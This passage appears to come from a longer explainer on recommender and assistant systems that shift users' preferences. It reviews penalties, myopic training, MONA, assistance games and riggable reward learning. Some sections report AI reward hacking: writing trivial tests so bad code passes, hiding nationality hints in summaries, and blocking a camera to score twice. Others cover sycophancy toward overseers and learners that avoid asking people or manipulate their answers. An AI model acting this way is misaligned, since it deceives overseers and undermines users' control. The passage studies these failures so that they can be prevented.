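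The distance formula also has a weakness. For the penalised policy, the distance from the starting preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, which is negative because the items suited people's old preferences better than their new ones. The formula can therefore reward a policy for serving tastes that people no longer have. Carroll and colleagues recognise that a system relying on the starting preferences alone would try to keep people as they are, so a penalty on change can replace an incentive to change people with an incentive to prevent them from changing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* considers a stricter rule, under which people's preferences must develop exactly as they would have done without the system. In most of its examples, the only policy that satisfies this rule is to do nothing.

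A company would not know how its users change, so the researchers repeated the test with a model learned from 7,500 simulated histories. The learned model estimated the unpenalised policy's sum at 7.17, when the true value was 3.36, and the penalised policy's sum at 15.15, when the true value was 15.52. It ranked the two policies correctly but greatly overestimated the sum for the one that changed people most, which is the policy a company would most need to be warned about.

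The estimate also depends on knowing how preferences lead to choices. Records only show what people picked, and someone who picks more football videos may like football more or may just be seeing more of it. Carroll and colleagues assumed that an item's chance of being picked rises exponentially with its value to the user and in proportion to how common it is in the selection. When they gave the model a somewhat wrong version of this rule, it still estimated preferences about as well as an exact calculation could. The wrong rule also predicted people's choices less accurately, so a company could compare rules by how well they predict choices. But real users may pick things out of habit or because an item is at the top of the screen, and two rules might predict the same clicks while implying different tastes.

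### Myopic training

Myopic training gives a system no credit for later rewards that come from changing someone. It doesn't require a diagram of people's minds or a model of their preferences. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the myopic policy pushed users in the same direction as the far-sighted one but much less strongly, and it got about 24% less engagement.

Companies might accept that loss more readily than the expense of the other methods. But myopia does not stop feedback loops or clickbait, and selecting systems by their long-term results can bring back the incentive to influence people. Many useful tasks also require planning. For example, a tutor trained only on a pupil's next answer would have little incentive to teach anything difficult.

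### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

A 2025 variant tries to recover the benefits of planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, train a system on one step at a time but add an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The system learns to choose the action with the highest

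immediate reward + approval.

The approval must come from the overseer's own foresight, without looking at what the action actually led to.

Suppose a sales chatbot flatters a customer early on. This earns no immediate reward but raises the chance of a sale ten replies later from 10% to 30%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with one point per sale would credit the flattery with an extra 0.2 points. Purely myopic training would reward neither the flattery nor a useful question about the customer's needs. Under MONA, the overseer can approve of the question and withhold approval from the flattery. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the flattery as part of a plan, as long as nothing about it seems helpful.

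Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that a MONA system has no incentive, in Everitt's sense, to control later states or later rewards. But it has an incentive to influence the approval it receives now, for example by making the overseer believe that an action will turn out well. The method therefore does not prevent sycophancy within a single reply. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) suggested that someone other than the user should evaluate a system. A separate evaluator would help if the system had won over its user, but a convincing wrong answer could still fool both of them.

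None of the three tests of MONA involved changing people. They dealt with related ways of earning reward without deserving it:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so simple that bad code could pass. MONA produced lower measured scores but better programs.
- A language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then made a decision from its own summary. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, and MONA did not.
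- An agent earned points for pushing a box into a hole while a camera watched. With a long enough horizon, it learned to block the camera and score twice, and with MONA it pushed in one box.

Keeping approval separate from outcomes was essential. In a variant of the loan test, the researchers based approval on the decisions a frozen copy of the model would make from each summary. The hints about nationality came back because they influenced the frozen copy too. Similarly, an overseer who approved recommendations based on whether users returned the next day would probably restore the incentive to change those users.

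An agent trained with MONA also misses good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to experts but proved brilliant. They judge MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommend better monitoring instead. They would reserve MONA for more capable systems, or for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

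A platform that makes billions of recommendations would need an automated overseer, and the only evidence on using one is preliminary. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect approval in the camera test with approval from trained classifiers. With perfect approval, the agent behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases and never blocked the camera to score twice. With the best classifier, it also never blocked the camera to score twice, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases and otherwise mostly failed at the task. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agent may not have had time to learn to cheat. The absence of cheating is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

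### Evidence from real users

A brief search of research preprints found no published test from 2025 or 2026 of path-specific objectives, the preference-shift penalty or MONA on the users of a real product, and no announced deployment. The search may have missed some, and companies may have run tests without publishing them. Many deployed recommenders are myopic, but usually because short-term prediction is simpler. Nobody seems to have compared myopic and far-sighted versions to see which changes people's tastes more.

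Simulated users are becoming more elaborate. *SimUSER* (2025), for example, uses language models to play people browsing a film site. When the site recommended only action and horror films, 50 simulated users rated those genres higher as they browsed, particularly after more than 20 pages. This resembles the exposure effect, in which people come to like what they see often. But a language model may have learned about that effect from its training text, and a penalty based on simulated users would be wrong wherever they misrepresent real people.

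A company could check the preference-shift estimator before using it in a penalty. The company would use the estimator to predict how people's choices would change under a random feed, give a small group such a feed for several months, and then offer that group and a comparison group the same items to see whether their choices differ as predicted. Testing a full remedy would take more care, because the recommender keeps learning from users during the test, as it probably did in the sleep-reminder experiment. Luo and colleagues conclude that platforms should judge an intervention by its long-term effects on the whole system. To test a remedy meant to protect people's preferences in this way, a company would give each group its own recommender and let both retrain as usual throughout the test.

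## Replacing the fixed target

Path-specific objectives, penalties and myopic training keep the original score and limit how a system can raise it. In *Human Compatible*, Russell instead proposes replacing the score. He argues that a machine should aim to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what they are, and should treat people's behaviour as evidence of those preferences. A feed built this way would treat a click as one clue to what the reader wants, and closing the app in disgust as another.

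### Uncertainty as a reason to ask

Researchers formalise this idea as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine receive the same score. The score depends on the person's preferences, which only the person knows. The machine starts with a range of guesses about those preferences and revises them as it watches what the person does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who developed the approach with Russell and others, discusses it in an interview with Filan (2021).

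The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes a babysitting robot that thinks a mother wants it to take her children to the park. When she barricades the door and screams at it not to go, it concludes that it was probably wrong and stays home. A robot with the fixed objective of getting the children to the park would treat the barricade as an obstacle.

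Uncertainty about what a person wants gives a machine a reason to ask. Suppose an assistant could cancel someone's gym membership, and it estimates a 60% chance that this would be worth 10 points to the person and a 40% chance that it would be worth −10. Cancelling straight away is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average. Asking first, and cancelling only if the person says yes, is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average, because a "no" prevents the loss. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their co-authors apply the same reasoning to an off switch, where a machine that is unsure whether its plan is good gains by letting the person stop it.

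In general, let U be the value of an action, unknown to the system, with doing nothing worth zero. If the person knows U and answers correctly, deferring to them is worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. This is never less than E[U], the expected value of acting without asking.

The advantage of asking shrinks if people make mistakes or the machine becomes confident. If the gym member gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e points, so it is no better than acting at once when e reaches 40%. If the assistant is instead 99% sure that the person wants to cancel, and the person answers wrongly 5% of the time, acting at once is worth 9.8 points and asking 9.4, so the assistant no longer asks. This is the problem of "fully updated deference". Once a machine has learned all it expects to learn, its uncertainty no longer gives it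 a reason to defer, even if its conclusion is wrong.

A machine that infers preferences from behaviour could well reach the wrong conclusion, because behaviour is evidence of preferences only if the machine knows how people choose. If it assumes people choose competently, it may infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's result that even a learner that favours simple explanations cannot rule out the possibility that people systematically choose what they like least.

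The assistance game also gives the assistant a reason not to manipulate the answer. If it talks the gym member into saying yes regardless of what they want, it learns nothing from the "yes", and cancelling is worth 2 points again instead of 6. But this depends on the assistant being unable to change what the person wants, which the standard assistance game ensures by treating preferences as fixed. If the assistant could make the person hate the gym, it would gain more by doing so than by asking, like the assistant that could remake a would-be novelist.

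### When a machine can influence what it learns

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies machines that learn their objective while already pursuing it. Its main example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to be. Becoming a banker earns 10 points if the parent says "banker", and becoming a doctor earns 1 point if the parent says "doctor". If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose the higher-scoring objective by asking the mother.

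Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, because the learner's actions change which objective it can expect to learn. A riggable learner may accept a loss that makes no sense under any objective it is considering. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 points is more than the 1 point available through the father.

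In an unriggable process, no action changes the expected result of learning, but manipulation is still possible. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is meant to be rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Under either rule, the rewarded winner is equally likely to be white or black, so the process is unriggable. But the program reverses the rule because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

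The strictest condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the right objective depends only on facts the learner cannot affect. The child's process meets this condition if the parents always agree, because asking either parent then only reveals what both already think.

The researchers tested these ideas in a small grid world. The learner can collect money, worth 10 points to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 point to a doctor, and it loses 0.1 points per move. They compared a standard learner, which adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, with a "counterfactual" learner, whose objective is whatever the mother would say if asked. The table shows both learners' scores, based on the mother's answer.

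| What the learner knows | What the standard learner does | Standard learner's score | Counterfactual learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Visits the mother to hear "banker", then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

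In the second case, the standard learner can predict the answer with certainty but avoids asking. Until it asks, its objective is an even mixture of the two careers, so the money is worth 5 points, half its full value of 10. After asking, it could earn only 1 point. An assistant with this fault might avoid asking users whether they still want its help.

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with a reward function written on paper in an envelope. If a machine is told to maximise whatever someone will write there in an hour, it can write the instructions itself. It gains nothing by writing them if it is told instead to maximise what someone would have written had the machine never been switched on.

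Defenders of assistance games can correctly reply that a machine with fixed initial beliefs about facts beyond its control cannot rig its learning, but this condition is difficult to meet. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, warns that even a process that looks like updating beliefs on evidence can be manipulated. Designers have to specify how facts about the world bear on preferences, and a rule such as "believe what the user says" gives the machine a reason to influence what the user says. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, which conflicts with the hope that people could keep correcting the machine as it learns.

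An uninfluenceable objective can also reward a machine for changing people. If designers permanently set the objective to "make people smile", the machine cannot change it, but can still achieve it by drugging people. Protecting the learning process therefore prevents a machine from choosing an easier goal, but does not necessarily prevent it from changing people to reach the goal it has.

### Which version of a person should judge

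If a person's preferences can change, the instruction "satisfy the person's preferences" is incomplete, because it doesn't specify which preferences to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight ways to complete it. One is to maximise real-time reward, as a feed scored on clicks does.

| Objective | Rule | Attraction | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person scores each step as they are at that step | The person living through a moment judges it | Can reward changing people into higher scorers |
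| Final | The person at the end scores every step | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores every earlier version of the person |
| Initial | The person at the start scores every step | Gives no extra credit for new preferences | Can lock in early preferences, or change the person in order to satisfy them |
| Natural-shift | The person scores each step as they would have been without the system | Allows for change that would have happened anyway | Gives no credit for helping people improve on that change, and can still reward influence |
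| Constrained | Real-time scoring, but preferences must develop as they would have without the system | Rules out influence on preferences | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The present person scores only the immediate result | Gives no credit for later gains from changing someone | Can still favour clickbait, and handles long tasks poorly |
| Privileged | One chosen set of preferences scores every step | Works well if the choice is right | Someone has to make the choice, and the system may still change the person |
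| Unambiguously desirable | Every version of the person must rate the system's behaviour at least as highly as inaction | No version is worse off by its own standards | Often permits only inaction |

The choice of objective matters for Bob, who comes to like conspiracy theories after seeing them. Under the real-time objective, converting him scores higher than leaving him alone only if there are at least three steps. Under the final objective, converting him scores higher even if there is only one step, because the converted Bob gives that step 100 points, while an unconverted Bob would give 10 for being left alone. The paper compares the final objective with the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback. A rater judges a reply after reading it, so the rating includes any effect the reply had on the rater's opinion.

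The initial objective protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracies, but it rewards the system for keeping him interested if he starts out liking them. Regularly asking him again may not help, because if the system has kept him interested, he will say he wants to stay that way.

Some proposals for a privileged objective would serve the person's ideal self. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, suggested in 2004 that the target should be what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody can collect ratings from an ideal self, so designers would have to infer its wishes from the actual person's behaviour, and they would have the same difficulty separating preferences from mistakes.

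The last objective in the table also requires the system to choose, among the policies that every version of the person accepts, one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. It therefore allows influence that all versions welcome, but in Bob's case no influence meets that condition. Over ten steps, the natural Bob gives constant exposure −1,000 points and inaction 100, so he vetoes the exposure. With the same numbers, the objective would also prevent the personal trainer from nudging Diana off her couch.

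### The unhappy poet

The initial objective seems to remove the reason to change people, because it doesn't count the preferences they have after changing. An example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows the flaw. Derek wants to be a poet even if it won't make him happy, but once his assistant has encouraged him to become one, he hates the life.

The changed Derek gives each step as a poet −10 points. To complete the example with made-up numbers, suppose that a step is a month, the original Derek gives each month as a poet 10 points, and a month without poetry is worth zero to both versions. The first month of encouragement only gets him started and is also worth zero. The totals over a year are:

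- If the original Derek scores every month, encouraging him earns 11 × 10 = 110 points and leaving him alone earns 0.
- If Derek scores each month as he is at the time, encouraging him earns 11 × (−10) = −110 points and leaving him alone earns 0.

An assistant scored by Derek's original preferences therefore turns him into someone who hates poetry and then keeps him writing it. Its objective doesn't reward changing his preferences, but it can't give him the career he wanted without changing them. Its score keeps rising as this continues, even though he becomes unhappier.

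The natural-shift objective gives the same result. Real-time scoring, however, converts Bob to conspiracy theories but does not influence Derek. An objective that prevents one of these outcomes can therefore permit the other.

Someone could defend the assistant's first decision because Derek knew that poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway, and many people accept hardship for something they value. That defence weakens each month if he asks to stop and the assistant continues to act on a wish he no longer has.

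### What people want to want

Derek's ambition was about what he would do. People also have wishes about what they like, which Ashton and Franklin (2022) call meta-preferences in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't. One of the researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out.

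Ashton and Franklin argue that methods for preventing or penalising preference shifts, including those of Carroll et al. and Farquhar et al., don't account for such wishes. A recommender that helped the mushroom hater learn to like mushrooms would have changed him in a way he wanted, while one that kept showing him steak because he always clicked on it would have preserved a taste he wanted to lose. They say causal analysis alone can't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones, so the system has to learn what people think of the changes.

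Ashton and Franklin also describe preferences about how a change happens. A person might be glad to lose interest in gambling after reading about the odds, but object if an app caused the same change by secretly making them anxious. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender predict how an item will change someone and ask for consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred and let them correct any mistakes.

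Meta-preferences are probably a steadier guide than clicks. Passing a fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants to eat without changing their wish to be healthy. But Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could try to change people's meta-preferences too, and then get their consent for everything that follows. They don't know how easy that would be.

Asking for consent can also influence the answer. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research showing that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them. In classic experiments, people favoured a medical treatment more when researchers described its results as survival rates rather than the equivalent death rates. Product testing could exploit this effect in consent requests, as in notices about opting out of a feed.

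### Norms for a system's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong basic target. People build their preferences out of reasons and values, which may conflict, and there may be no common scale for comparing them. Using a single score means assuming that someone has already made those comparisons. That may be reasonable for a narrow task but not for an assistant involved in much of a person's life.

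Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow normative standards suited to their social roles. A narrow tool would follow standards for its task, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate these standards. The researchers present this as a research agenda rather than a finished method.

Suppose a client becomes happier as they become more dependent on a counselling chatbot. A chatbot scored on the client's satisfaction would score higher by encouraging that dependence. A standard for counsellors could forbid encouraging it, however satisfied the client was, and changes in the client would not alter the standard. The standard would also apply to the first such client, before anyone had data on how dependence develops.

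However, people disagree about what a good assistant does, and some systems have no obvious human counterpart. A video feed resembles an editor in some ways and a shopkeeper in others, and the two roles have different duties. Developers would also need a way to train systems to meet the standard. If raters judge whether a reply meets it, a system can be rewarded for only appearing to meet it, as with any other kind of approval.

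### Teaching, therapy and legitimate influence

All of these proposals need someone to decide which influence is legitimate. Data can show how people change and what they say before and after, but the scores alone can't justify protecting Bob while encouraging Diana. A designer could add more information, such as whether the change rests on true beliefs, but would still have to decide why that matters and how much.

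One way to avoid the decision is to forbid systems to change what people want. Three objectives that would protect a child from a manipulative tutor in this way would also rule out a good one. Suppose a child rates each reading lesson −2 and no lesson 0, but would come to love books after a year of lessons. The constrained objective forbids the lessons if the child would not have developed that love without the system's influence. Under the initial objective, the system avoids the lessons because the child dislikes them now. Under the unambiguously desirable objective, the child's current reluctance is enough to rule them out.

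Therapy raises the same difficulty with adults. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes Charlie, who has unhealthy patterns of thought and endorses them. A therapy chatbot trained to satisfy his present preferences would probably encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them without the chatbot. Many people go to therapy because they want help to change, so a chatbot that did not change what they want would fail them.

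*Constructive Alignment* points out that schools and public-health bodies already shape preferences deliberately, for example by teaching fairness or discouraging smoking. These examples show that influence can be acceptable, but a company's feed differs from a school. People can ask a teacher about the purpose of a lesson, and parents can complain to the school, while a feed's users may not know what it is designed to achieve.

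A designer can set rules about a therapy chatbot's methods without first deciding which version of the client is right. The rules could require the chatbot to state its aim, give honest reasons and stop when the client asks. Such rules would exclude much of what Susser and colleagues call manipulation, but they would not settle whether a tutor should keep encouraging a child who asks to stop, or whether Derek's assistant should have encouraged him at all.
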